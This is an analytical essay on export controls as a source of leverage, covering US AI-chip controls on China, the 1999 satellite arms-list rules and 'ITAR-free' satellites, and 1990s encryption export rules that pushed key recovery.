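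The best evidence for strict controls is what happened to Huawei's AI chips. Allen recalls in his Senate subcommittee testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, that Huawei launched its Ascend 910 in mid-2019. The chip was made with a 7-nanometre process, a more advanced generation of manufacturing that Nvidia's AI chips did not reach until 2020. Customers were waiting, because Beijing had ordered all government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove foreign technology within three years. But Huawei only designed the chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chip manufacturing, made it with American tools, and the American rules of 2020 ended that arrangement.

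In this case the control lowered *s* directly, because the substitute depended on controlled goods. The setback was partly temporary. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cites reports that Huawei later used shell companies to trick TSMC into making two million chiplets, the pieces of silicon that Huawei assembles into its Ascend processors.

### A frontier that keeps moving

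Leverage is more likely to last if *v* keeps rising. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns, in April 2018 and never received it. When Allen testified, the company had been at the 7-nanometre generation for years. Thomas Howell notes in CSIS's *Export Controls* that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips are made with a 3-nanometre process. Chinese chips can therefore improve steadily and still fall further behind.

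Black-market prices roughly show how much Chinese buyers value the difference. In their debate with Macchiavelli in *Back & Forth 5*, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS write that Chinese AI developers pay double the market price for smuggled leading-edge chips. Allen puts the market price at $25,000 to $60,000. A developer that pays double rather than use a Chinese chip would gain at least $25,000 to $60,000 per chip if it could buy legally. That suggests *v* − *s* is large when the only alternative is a Chinese chip. But if the developer can get all the smuggled chips it needs, those chips are its substitute, and Washington can threaten it with little more than the extra cost.

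Smuggled chips reportedly arrive in small, irregular batches. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours strict controls, points out in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that this makes it hard to build the large clusters used to train AI models. So *v* − *s* is probably greatest for the developers training the largest models, whose safety practices a foreign government would most want to influence.

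FDD also argues that Beijing will never let Washington turn market access into leverage. It predicts that if the controls ended, Chinese firms would stockpile American parts, copy what they could and then stop buying. Howell's account of the H200 chip gives this some support. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents that the chip was "not permitted" to enter the country, although Washington had issued export licences. Beijing told technology companies to halt their orders, and later let only a handful import some. Howell, however, opposes wider controls and thinks the existing ones pushed China toward self-sufficiency.

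However, FDD's argument is a problem for anyone who wants to use the controls to bargain. If Beijing refuses American chips even when it can get them, it is unlikely to accept conditions in exchange for them. Controls might then keep Chinese AI developers weaker for years without giving the United States much influence over what they do.

### Using the delay

Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's technological progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He wants the United States to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in its own innovation. The earlier CSIS paper on the limits of chip controls, which Wessner wrote with Sujai Shivakumar and Thomas Howell, called the controls "at best a short-term palliative" because Chinese firms don't have to match the best Western products.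 Something "nearly as good" can meet China's needs, win market share and fund the next attempt.

Wessner and his co-authors also reject the comparison with the Cold War. The technologies the West kept from the Soviet Union were often large and slow to change, such as aircraft engines, and the United States sold the Soviets little except grain. Chips are tiny, companies make them by the million, and American and Chinese supply chains are closely linked. In one case, Singapore charged three men over $390 million of servers that contained banned Nvidia chips and reportedly ended up in Malaysia. Chip-making machines are more like the Cold War goods, because they are heavy, made in small numbers, and hard to install and maintain. Controls on the machines should therefore last longer than controls on the chips.

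Girishankar and Borman are more enthusiastic about controls, but they too think a delay is worth having only if Americans use it to invest and develop new technology. Such investment could also lengthen the delay. If it produces better chips, *v* rises and China's substitutes have more catching up to do.

The value of a delay also depends on what happens during it. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, if very powerful AI arrives soon, controls could keep China from deploying it at scale at a crucial time; if it takes much longer, China will probably have its own advanced chip industry by then, and American companies will have given up sales for little benefit. Events since have favoured the short timetable. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, described AI models that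 build their successors without human help as not yet possible but perhaps close.

Ansari makes a similar argument about governing AI through its hardware. A government could require advanced chips to contain circuits that count how much computation they perform, or that stop the chip unless somebody renews its licence. It can impose this only while it has authority over the few firms able to make such chips, which in 2023 were TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Ansari cites other researchers' estimates that developing the circuits would take between 18 months and four years, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari wrote, the chips would be in place between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. The manufacturing advantage erodes by about 2036 in Ansari's optimistic scenario and by about 2032 in the pessimistic one. By the earlier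 date, only the fastest programme would have finished, and only if work had begun at once.

These dates depend on more than who owns chip factories. Developers are learning to train models on widely scattered machines. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) across several continents, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest models. Better algorithms also achieve the same result with less computation. Both trends could make a large supply of the best chips less valuable, even if China never built another factory. Monitoring could also shorten the period of leverage, because a buyer may prefer an inferior chip to one that a foreign government can switch off.

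How long leverage remains usable also depends on how much a demand burdens the buyer. Suppose leverage over a buyer starts at 120 and falls by 10 a year. The controller could enforce a demand for nine years if it imposes a burden of 30, but for only three years if the burden is 90. If the controller spent four years designing an ambitious inspection scheme with a burden of 90, its leverage would have fallen to 80, too little to get the scheme accepted.

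### Where the views part

Almost everyone agrees that controls made China want its own chips and tools more. Castro reports that Huawei executives openly acknowledge the role of American policy. The dispute is about how much sooner the substitutes arrived because of the controls. Macchiavelli, who is critical of controls, says there is little or no empirical evidence on the size of the effect.

Rhodium Group estimates the compute gap in 2030 under a looser and a stricter scenario. It defines the gap as the computing capacity installed in the United States divided by the total available to Chinese firms. In the looser scenario, Washington bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American computing capacity through large American cloud companies. In the stricter one, Washington enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

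| Compute gap in 2030 | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strictly enforced controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves a wider gap in both columns. But if strict enforcement is the reason China succeeds, and China would have struggled under looser controls, the gap in 2030 is 5 times under either policy. The United States would still have had a larger lead before then, since Rhodium Group puts the gap in 2027 at 12 times under strict enforcement and 7 times under the looser approach. Someone who expects the crucial years to come before 2030 could therefore accept the whole erosion argument and still want strict controls.

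Records of when Chinese factories first adopted domestic tools would give better evidence on causation, if they covered tools of similar difficulty that came under control at different dates. If adoption jumped for restricted tools but not for the others, that would weaken Allen's argument. If both rose together, that would weaken the erosion argument, but less than it might seem. Yangtze Memory began replacing American tools before any significant control applied to it, so fear of future controls probably sped up the adoption of unrestricted tools too, and the comparison would miss that part of the effect.

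The two sides disagree less about the importance of how difficult a machine is to replace. Even the critics accept that some machines are much harder to replace than others, but they expect China to find ways around the hardest ones, for instance through advanced packaging. Allen's view would look much weaker if Chinese factories began making leading-edge chips in commercial quantities with domestic lithography machines, or without such machines at all. A long stall would count against his opponents, because Chinese toolmakers now have money and willing customers, and their most advanced tools should improve quickly if a lack of customers was what held them back.

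Girishankar and Borman argue that when the United States acts alone, the greater danger to American firms is foreign competitors that keep selling to China, so allies must close off other sources of supply. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* argues against controls, using satellites, encryption and computer chips as examples. It says foreign companies were displacing American software makers until Washington lifted its restrictions on encryption. If those companies could sell freely throughout, the episode is evidence against unilateral controls but does not show what joint controls would have done. The most useful cases for settling whether joint controls last longer would be joint controls that quickly produced substitutes, or unilateral ones that held for a decade or more.

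People also disagree about whether the United States gains more influence from a wide lead over China or from China's continued dependence on American technology. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many others who favour strict controls want to preserve the American lead in compute, partly because they think the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if China slows too. Opponents, including Nvidia's former head Jensen Huang, want China to keep relying on American chips. A lead lets the United States do some things without China's agreement, but to use either a lead or dependence as leverage, Washington must make offers or threats that Beijing believes.

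CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* proposes compute as the main measure of the competition because, without an agreed measure, analysts praise controls one moment and condemn them the next. Measuring compute would help track the gap, but it may overstate how much the gap matters. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. If they are right, a country short of chips may still obtain very capable models. Measuring influence would require cases in which Chinese companies or officials changed their behavior to obtain or keep chips. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases are a problem for both camps, since unrestricted purchases would have narrowed the compute gap and also increased China's dependence.

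## Satellites: did the export rules create their own competitors?

Critics of unilateral controls have long used communications satellites as their main example. In 1999 the United States began treating every satellite as a weapon for export purposes, while European governments continued to treat commercial ones as dual-use goods. American companies lost market share, and a French manufacturer started selling a satellite it called "ITAR-free", meaning that it contained no parts subject to the American arms rules. Many people concluded, from figures that are weaker than they look, that the control had created its own competitor. A fall in American sales also doesn't measure how much leverage Washington lost over China, the country Congress was worried about.

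### From the arms list to the trade list and back

Commercial satellites came under the American arms rules in 1976. In the 1980s President Reagan allowed companies to launch them on European and then Chinese rockets. Chinese launches sold for up to 65 per cent less than Western ones, according to *The Dilemma of National Security and International Cooperation in Outer Space* (Mineiro, 2011), a doctoral thesis in law. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress banned launches of these satellites in China unless the president waived the ban, and presidents repeatedly did.

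In February 1996 a Chinese rocket exploded while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers would not cover further launches until outsiders had reviewed the cause. Loral chaired the review, which included engineers from its American competitor Hughes but no US government officials. The companies allegedly gave China their findings without permission. Critics feared this would make Chinese missiles more accurate, because China's launch rockets were closely related to its long-range missiles.

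Later that year the Clinton administration moved commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's more permissive list. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, a critique published by CSIS, puts the explosion after this change, but Kan (2003), in *China*, a Congressional Research Service chronology, dates it to February, before the change. Some members of Congress blamed the looser rules for the breach. But a satellite licence did not cover data about the rocket. Dwyer, Gettliffe and colleagues (2012) report in *The Global Impact of ITAR on the For-Profit and Non-Profit Space Communities* that the Commerce Department had approved the companies' actions despite having no authority over rockets.

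The *New York Times* reported in April 1998 that the Justice Department was investigating, and later that year Congress passed a law returning all satellites and their components to the arms list. It took effect on 15 March 1999. The law was passed before the Cox Report, which people often credit for it. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox approved that report on 30 December 1998 and published a declassified version the following May. Loral denied having passed on any significant technology, but agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed in 2003 to pay $32 million.

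### A veto that depended on parts

Europe, the only other large exporter of communications satellites, did not adopt matching rules. The United States could still control many European satellites because they contained American components, and the arms rules apply however small the American content is. In 1999 virtually every European satellite of comparable quality used American technology. This gave the United States something close to a veto over which satellites Europe could send to China, for sale or for launch, but only while European manufacturers needed the American parts.

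In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space adopted a policy of building communications satellites without parts covered by the American export rules. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* records that a Chinese rocket launched the first one on 12 April 2005, and that Alcatel won two large Chinese contracts the same year. The launch came six years after the American law took effect and three after Alcatel adopted its policy. Alcatel modified its existing Spacebus 4000 rather than designing a whole new satellite, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), a trade magazine article. The French space agency and the European Space Agency paid part of the cost.

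Component makers had to adapt too. Com Dev, a Canadian supplier, told the magazine that it took 10 to 12 months to make a spacecraft filter, and three months was too long to wait for a licence to import a connector, so it bought fewer American parts. Its vice president of engineering said that European manufacturers were writing contracts that penalised suppliers for using American arms-listed parts if this affected their programmes. He added that European satellites cost more than American ones, but customers were willing to pay extra to avoid the rules.

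Some of these substitutes already existed. For example, European companies sold the amplifier tubes that satellites use to strengthen their signals, while American makers of similar tubes still needed arms licences. American firms could therefore lose business to existing competitors, even if the control created no new ones.

### Market-share figures and who paid for them

The figure that people cite most often is a fall in the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05. It appears in the Air Force Research Laboratory and Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which the Pentagon commissioned, and it therefore looks like an official statistic. But when Mineiro traced the market-share data, they came from annual reports of the Satellite Industry Association, which was lobbying Congress to repeal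 the 1999 law. A consulting firm, Futron, prepared those reports for the association without citing sources. (Mineiro's own research had support from a Boeing fellowship, though his conclusions about the industry's data are hardly flattering to it.)

The association and Futron also carried out a study in 2001, funded by a California state agency. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported its main finding, that the American share fell by 30 percentage points, to 45 per cent, in 2000. *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a 2006 essay by Ryan Zelnio in The Space Review, gave an even larger drop, from 83 per cent to 50, without citing a source. Zelnio changed these figures to 80 and 60 per cent in a peer-reviewed article the next year, but two law journal articles later repeated the original ones.

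Mineiro puts most trust in a 2007 study that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, did for the Pentagon. The institute built its own database of launches and checked it against other sources. The study covers communications satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. These satellites made up almost all of the export market.

| What the American share refers to | Before | After | Where the figure comes from |
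|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing revenue, including government satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) | Satellite Industry Association |
| Satellite orders | 75% | 45% (2000) | Same association, with Californian state money |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% | 50% | Zelnio in The Space Review, no source given |
| Contracts open to competition | 80% | 60% | Zelnio, a year later |
| Geostationary communications satellites | 68% (1995–99) | 58% (1999–2006) | Institute for Defense Analyses, for the Pentagon |
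| Satellite exports | over 70% (1995) | under 30% (2005) | Dwyer and colleagues, citing earlier reports |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. The association's revenue figures include military and scientific satellites, which governments usually buy at home. In the late 1990s, two large American government science satellites, Terra and the Chandra X-ray observatory, brought in an estimated $2.8 billion. Another 110 satellites were launched in the same years for two commercial networks in lower orbits. Revenue from all these satellites raised the starting point, so some of the later fall was a return to normal. Zelnio's second pair of figures leaves out contracts that only one country's manufacturers could win, so they show competition more clearly.

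The industry's revenue figures count a satellite in the year it is launched, usually two or three years after it is ordered. The revenue share fell from about 60 per cent to about 40 between 1999 and 2001, but operators had ordered most of the satellites launched in those years before the law could have influenced them. Mineiro therefore considers it "extremely unlikely" that the law explains much of that fall. He attributes part of what he calls a steady decline after 2001 to the rules. But by his own reading of the data, the share stayed at about 40 per cent from 2001 to 2007 and then dropped to about 30 in 2008.

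The defence institute's figures show that four American companies fared differently under the same law. Boeing's share fell from 31 per cent to 20, a loss slightly larger than the decline for all American manufacturers together. Lockheed Martin lost five points, while Loral and Orbital gained three each. Boeing had other troubles, including losing a guaranteed customer when it no longer owned a stake in the operator PanAmSat. But the rules may also have hurt it more than its rivals. The head of Telesat, a Canadian operator, said in 2003 that problems with the arms rules were worse at Boeing than at Lockheed Martin.

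Estimates of lost sales are no more consistent. The 2007 Pentagon assessment drew on a survey of 274 companies and business units, of which 202 replied, and put lost foreign sales at $2.35 billion over 2003–06. That was about 1 per cent of American space revenue, or 17 per cent of foreign sales. The companies were legally obliged to answer, but they had an interest in looser rules and judged for themselves why each sale had failed. SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA* reports a claim by the Aerospace Industries Association, another lobby group, that satellite manufacturers lost $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009. That is more than three times as much per year, even though it covers only part of the industry surveyed.

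Companies in the survey blamed their lost sales mainly on slow licence processing. The State Department denied fewer than 1 per cent of arms licence applications from 2003 to 2006. Many of the customers were in allied countries, and Washington wasn't threatening them or asking them for anything, so the delays cost American firms money without giving the government any bargaining power.

### Orders that moved in one year

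A company can't develop a new line of satellites in a year. Building even an established model could take up to 18 months. When orders for American satellites fell suddenly in 2000, customers must therefore have gone to manufacturers that already had models to sell.

The number of orders was also small. California, where most large American satellite makers were, took 16 orders for geostationary satellites in 1998 and 13 in 2000, while European manufacturers went from 6 to 16. Counting only these two groups, California's share fell from 73 to 45 per cent, although it lost just three orders. If it had kept its 1998 share of the larger total, it would have won 21 orders in 2000, about eight more than it did. The State Department said at the time that stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites had contributed to the decline.

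European manufacturers had been offering geostationary models similar to the American ones since at least 1998, according to the defence institute. By 2001 the two were similar in power, expected lifetime and capacity. In terms of *v* and *s*, an operator's best substitute was already nearly as good as the American product when Congress acted, so the extra paperwork only had to outweigh a small difference to make the operator switch.

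Alcatel's growth fits this explanation better than it fits the story of a new competitor. Zelnio reports that the company's market share rose from around 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, but its first ITAR-free satellite did not fly until 2005. None of that share came from ITAR-free satellites if it measures revenue, though some could have if it measures orders. The defence institute's figures, which run to 2006, show a smaller rise for the same business, from 11 per cent to 16.

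The best evidence that the rules cost American firms business comes from the choices of particular customers. Mineiro used the defence institute's data to follow operators that had bought at least four satellites. Most of those that had always bought from one side kept doing so, but four that had bought only American satellites before 1999 began to buy European ones: Apstar, Intelsat, SES Astra and Telesat. Telesat bought fifteen from American companies, then switched entirely to European suppliers. Its head complained that licensing delays made it hard to get basic information about American satellites. Intelsat's director-general said the company would pay slightly more for a non-American satellite to get proper access to the manufacturer.

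Some customers kept buying American satellites. JCSat of Japan had bought from both American and European manufacturers before 1999 and bought only American satellites afterwards. Intelsat continued to prefer American manufacturers overall. Zelnio also counts Arabsat as a customer that left Lockheed Martin out of fear of the rules, but Mineiro lists it among the operators that had always bought European. Rob Peckham, a former president of the launch company Sea Launch, told Via Satellite that the rules had a significant effect in only a small percentage of cases. The examples of Telesat and Intelsat are still hard to dismiss, because both companies cited the rules at the time as a reason for their decisions.

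### Hoffner's rebuttal

Hoffner argues that ITAR-free satellites did much less damage to American industry than policymakers believed. His most striking evidence is that the American share of manufacturing revenue was recovering by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, higher than before the 1999 law, even though the law was still in force. Studies of the rules usually stopped at 2008 or earlier, so they missed the recovery.

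He also objects to using 1996–98 as the period before the controls. Satellites had been on the arms list for most of the previous two decades, and revenue appears in the figures only at launch. The 1996–98 figures therefore include many satellites that operators had ordered in the early 1990s, under the arms rules. The comparison is really between two periods of control, although the 1999 law made the later rules stricter.

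Then there was the telecoms crash. Iridium and Globalstar, which owned the two big satellite networks of the late 1990s, went bankrupt. Teledesic cancelled plans for a large network, and half a million Americans in telecommunications lost their jobs within two years. A slump in world demand wouldn't by itself reduce the American *share* of sales, but American companies had done especially well out of the boom, so they had more to lose when it ended.

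Hoffner adds that hardly anyone was selling ITAR-free satellites by 2014, when the United States relaxed its rules. Finally, he thinks foreign competition was bound to grow. Europe and China wanted space industries for security, jobs and wider technological benefits, and both had begun work on their own satellite navigation systems by 2002. He asks why, if American controls were the main cause, Europe did not invest more in the 1980s, when the arms rules already applied.

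The points about timing and the crash are convincing, but the 69 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from the same industry association, whose totals include military and other government satellites. An American military satellite adds to the American share whether or not foreign customers are coming back. If Mineiro is right that the share was about 30 per cent in 2008, it more than doubled in five years while the export rules stayed the same. Launches of a few expensive government satellites could produce such a jump. The figure shows that the controls did not ruin American satellite manufacturing, but we would need data on export orders to tell whether foreign customers had returned.

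A plausible answer to his question about the 1980s is that European satellites became technically competitive only in the late 1990s. A customer annoyed by the American rules in 1985 had few good alternatives, and a European company trying to replace American parts would have had more work to do. The 1999 law tightened the rules just as switching became easy.

### American chips in an "ITAR-free" satellite

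The State Department (2013) announced in August that it had reached a settlement with Aeroflex, a New York electronics company, over alleged violations of arms export law. In its charging letter, which SpaceNews quoted at length, the department alleged 158 violations. According to the letter, between 2001 and 2003 Aeroflex shipped to France 100 chips that it had hardened against radiation and customised for the Spacebus 4000 satellite, and the chips were later launched from China. The department said this had harmed national security by giving China "a more reliable satellite capability".

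The letter gives a more complicated account than Hoffner, who writes that American suppliers had "simply neglected" to get export licences. Aeroflex had treated its chips as dual-use goods, relying on guidance from the Commerce Department, although only the State Department could decide whether they belonged on the arms list. The State Department had once ruled that a particular Aeroflex chip did belong there, and the company failed to apply the same reasoning to similar products. It eventually reported most of the violations itself. The settlement included an $8 million fine, half of it suspended to reflect what Aeroflex was spending on better compliance. A lawyer writing on the Export Law Blog doubted most of the State Department's charges about satellite parts, but thought those about the Spacebus chips had some merit.

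Thales Alenia Space, the successor to Alcatel's satellite business, admitted that "ITAR-free" had been a misnomer. It said unnamed American suppliers had misdescribed their products, and it stopped selling the satellites. This weakens Hoffner's claim that the near-absence of ITAR-free satellites by 2014 shows how little they mattered. The product disappeared after an American investigation, so we can't infer that customers had lost interest.

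The case also shows that designing out controlled American parts was harder than advertised. Three years after Alcatel's first ITAR-free launch, Via Satellite was still describing the product as a European success. Throughout that time, American law applied to the satellite, although its makers thought they had escaped it. European manufacturers also had property or investments in the United States, so they had reason to take the State Department seriously. Washington therefore retained more leverage over them than either side realised, but it had not kept the parts out of China. SpaceNews reported that, in a similar case, the State Department found that at least 520 chips from Intersil, another American company, had passed through Hong Kong to a Chinese institute working on satellite and missile computers.

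### The 2014 reform

By the time Aeroflex settled, Congress had already voted to let the president take satellites off the arms list. Most of the changes took effect in November 2014. Hoffner thinks ITAR-free satellites gave politicians a popular argument for the reform, but that falling defence budgets were a stronger reason, since the commercial market could make up some of the difference. He also stresses that the reform was politically safe because it left China out.

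Wolf (2014) explained in *Space Export Controls Update*, a Commerce Department presentation, that Congress had prohibited exports of the transferred satellites and components to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. He later said that no American content could go to China, however insignificant and even inside a foreign-made product. A European company that wants to launch from China therefore cannot rely on the 25 per cent threshold that applies to most dual-use goods, and still has to remove every American part. The president of the Satellite Industry Association had told Congress that its members were seeking no change in the restrictions on China.

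### What China lost and what it built

Washington wanted Chinese companies to stop spreading missile technology, and Kan lists among the questions for Congress whether the United States should use access to commercial launches as leverage for that purpose. From September 2001, sanctions over missile sales also blocked satellite exports to China. The United States imposed new sanctions in September 2003, which suggests that the earlier pressure had not achieved its aim.

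China stood to lose two things. One was the chance to buy good foreign satellites, but American leverage there was weak because other suppliers backfilled the orders. Zelnio wrote in early 2006 that no Chinese operator had chosen a satellite subject to American rules since 1999, and that European and Israeli companies had received more than six Chinese orders instead. He estimated the loss to the American economy at $1.5 billion to $3 billion.

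The other was income from launching foreign satellites, and the controls had more effect on this. Because nearly all Western satellites contained American parts, the embargo covered European ones too. No president granted a waiver after 1998, and Kan found that China made no commercial satellite launches between 2000 and late 2003. Alcatel's 2005 launch opened a way round the embargo. Eutelsat, a large European operator, later booked a Chinese launch for a satellite without American components. Press reports put the saving at 40 per cent of a typical $100 million price. So Washington could withhold most of this business for about six years, and some of it for longer, but there is no sign that it obtained a concession.

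China was also improving its own rockets and satellites. After failed launches in 1992, 1995 and 1996, it reported 27 consecutive successes from October 1996 to the end of 2002. Kan notes that this record raised the question of whether American technology had contributed. If so, China learned from American companies before Congress tightened the rules, and it kept that knowledge despite the later embargo.

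The state-owned China Academy of Space Technology developed a large communications satellite, the DFH-4, and by early 2006 had sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. A Chinese rocket launched the Venezuelan satellite in October 2008. Chinese operators were still buying European satellites in 2011, however, and Mineiro expected them to prefer Chinese ones only when the quality was comparable. In a 2012 report required by Congress, the administration conceded that China had made "significant advances in space operational capability" during its years under sanctions, as the Washington Free Beacon's *The Star Fighters* noted.

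It is hard to say how much of this the American rules caused. The academy's president had said in 1993, when China was still launching American satellites, that the academy hoped to sell satellites of world standard by 2000, a date China missed. The embargo therefore did not start the programme, but the rules may have helped China find buyers. According to Zelnio, Nigeria and Venezuela were among the countries that feared American export policy, though neither was the target of the 1999 law.

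## Encryption: an export rule used to change how products were built

US encryption rules, unlike the satellite rules, offered companies a definite bargain. From the end of 1996, companies could export stronger encryption if they promised to develop products that gave the authorities a way to obtain the keys. The government was using a control on sales to change how products were designed, much as some people now hope to do by attaching safety conditions to AI chips. More than 60 companies submitted plans for such products, but the government began dropping the demand within two years.

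### Why a 40-bit key was weak

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In software, the key is a string of bits, each a one or a zero. An attacker without the key can try every possible key until the message makes sense, which is called a brute-force search. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

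The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a committee of scientists, lawyers and former intelligence officials, describes a search of this kind. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used one $83,000 graphics computer to find a 40-bit key in eight days. The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every possible key.

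Later attacks were much faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a 2001 history of the debate, reports that a network of nearly 100,000 PCs found a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. The last column of the table assumes the network tried every key in that time, or about 900 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all on the student's computer | Time at 900 billion keys a second |
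|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | about 1 second |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | about 2,750 years | 22 hours |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | 13 trillion trillion years | 12 billion billion years |

A 56-bit key therefore went from fairly safe to breakable within a few years, while a 128-bit key remained far from breakable. The export rules used key length as their measure of strength, although careless software can expose a key of any length.

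### Weak exports and weak products at home

The State Department treated encryption as a munition, and until 1983 it required a separate licence for every export. A 1992 agreement with the software industry let companies sell mass-market programs abroad under the Commerce Department's easier rules if the programs used either of two approved encryption methods with a 40-bit key. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could usually get stronger encryption. The National Research Council committee found no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

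American law put no limit on encryption inside the United States, but the export rules still affected the encryption Americans used. American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and selling two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in American shops, but far more Americans used the version on its website, which had 40-bit keys because a foreigner might download it. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it, but the committee expected that many wouldn't.

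After talking to senior officials, the committee concluded that the controls had two purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption. Intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read fewer messages, so the arrival of a substitute would not by itself mean the policy had failed. The second purpose was to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed, since anyone who wanted to export a product had to show officials how it worked.

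The committee thought the controls had caused some delay. Few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software, and American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales. But most Americans didn't use encryption either, although they were free to, so lack of interest probably explained part of the delay abroad. The committee also explained that officials cared about popular products, even though determined users could already protect themselves, because 20 million copies of a good encryption program abroad might threaten American intelligence, while two copies would not.

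The Clinton administration first tried to influence product design by setting an example. In 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for government telephones, with two federal agencies each holding part of the key. The administration hoped companies would adopt the chip too, but they objected to the government holding keys. In 1995 it proposed easing export rules for software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved outside party held a copy of the key, and it made a broader offer the next year.

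### The offer of December 1996

President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026 on 15 November 1996, moving commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) published the terms on 30 December in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996). The rule favoured "key recovery", in which an approved agent keeps a spare key, or another way to unscramble the messages, and gives it to the authorities when they make a lawful request.

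| What the company wanted to export | What it had to do |
|---|---|
| Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | Pass a single review, which could take as little as seven days |
| Products of up to 56 bits without key recovery | Submit a plan to build or sell key-recovery products and report progress every six months; the offer ended in December 1998 |
| Products of any key length with key recovery | Pass a single review and name an acceptable agent to hold the keys |
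| Anything else | Apply for a licence and wait for a decision on the particular case |

Each plan was a letter from senior management that set benchmarks and milestones, and the bureau could refuse to renew the permission if the company missed them. Key-recovery products had to resist attempts to disable key recovery. They could exchange messages with ordinary products only if the agent could decrypt the traffic in at least one direction, so the rule also affected some people who had never bought a key-recovery product.

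The agent had to produce keys within two hours of a lawful request, without the user's knowledge. It had to give the bureau the names, birth dates and social security numbers of staff with access to keys, and show that they either held a security clearance or had clean criminal records and good credit. The bureau could accept foreign agents, and a company could hold its own keys if it met similar conditions.

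The order also addressed in advance the objection that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. It declared that exports might do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and exempted encryption from the usual provisions on foreign availability. The bureau's rule also removed the allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content, so encryption moved to the more lenient rulebook without two of its main advantages.

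The government had much more leverage over the companies than over their customers. For a company, *v* was what it could earn with 56-bit exports and *s* was what it could earn without them. Complying at first required little more than writing a plan, so even a modest difference between *v* and *s* would make it worthwhile. But the policy could succeed only if people used the recoverable products. A foreign customer who complied had to let someone else hold the keys, and could instead use a foreign product or a free download without that condition.

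### Sixty plans

Within eight months, 37 companies had submitted plans, and the bureau had approved 32 and rejected none. Only eight had asked for a review of key-recovery products themselves. Reinsch (1999) told a Senate committee in *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* that more than 60 companies had submitted plans. He was then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, and he later co-wrote the CSIS study of chip controls.

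These numbers are good evidence that the government could get companies to make promises and do some development work, but weak evidence that it changed what people used. The plans described what companies intended to do, and neither Reinsch nor the Congressional Research Service reports how many customers adopted the resulting products. Some of those products would have existed without the rule, because businesses wanted a way to recover stored files when an employee lost a key. They had much less need for spare keys to emails and phone calls, which the police and intelligence agencies wanted to intercept.

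Some companies cooperated with the policy while campaigning against it. A group formed the Key Recovery Alliance in 1996 to identify what was stopping key-recovery products from becoming marketable. In March 1998, members of that alliance were among more than 100 companies and organisations that founded Americans for Computer Privacy, which lobbied against controls on strong encryption and against compulsory key recovery.

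### Why the government dropped the condition

In September 1998 Vice President Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products to all but seven countries without promising anything about key recovery. New rules that December ended the requirement for plans and six-monthly progress reports. Commerce Secretary William Daley had said earlier in the year that the policy was right but its implementation was a failure.

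One problem was that the reward for promising key recovery, permission to export 56-bit encryption, had lost its value. Customers could read in the news that people were breaking 56-bit keys. Industry groups welcomed the 1998 change and immediately asked for stronger encryption. Faster computers made the government's offer worth less every year, even if foreign rivals did nothing.

The government also needed other countries to adopt key recovery, since otherwise customers could avoid it by buying abroad. In September 1997 Robert S. Litt, a Justice Department official, told Congress that "a consensus is now emerging" in much of the world for such systems (*Testimony of Robert S. Litt*). This was too optimistic. In guidelines issued that year, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, said only that national policies "may allow" access to keys. In October the European Commission expressed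 strong reservations about requiring key recovery. Canada, Finland, France, Germany and Taiwan then announced they were relaxing or dropping their own key-recovery rules.

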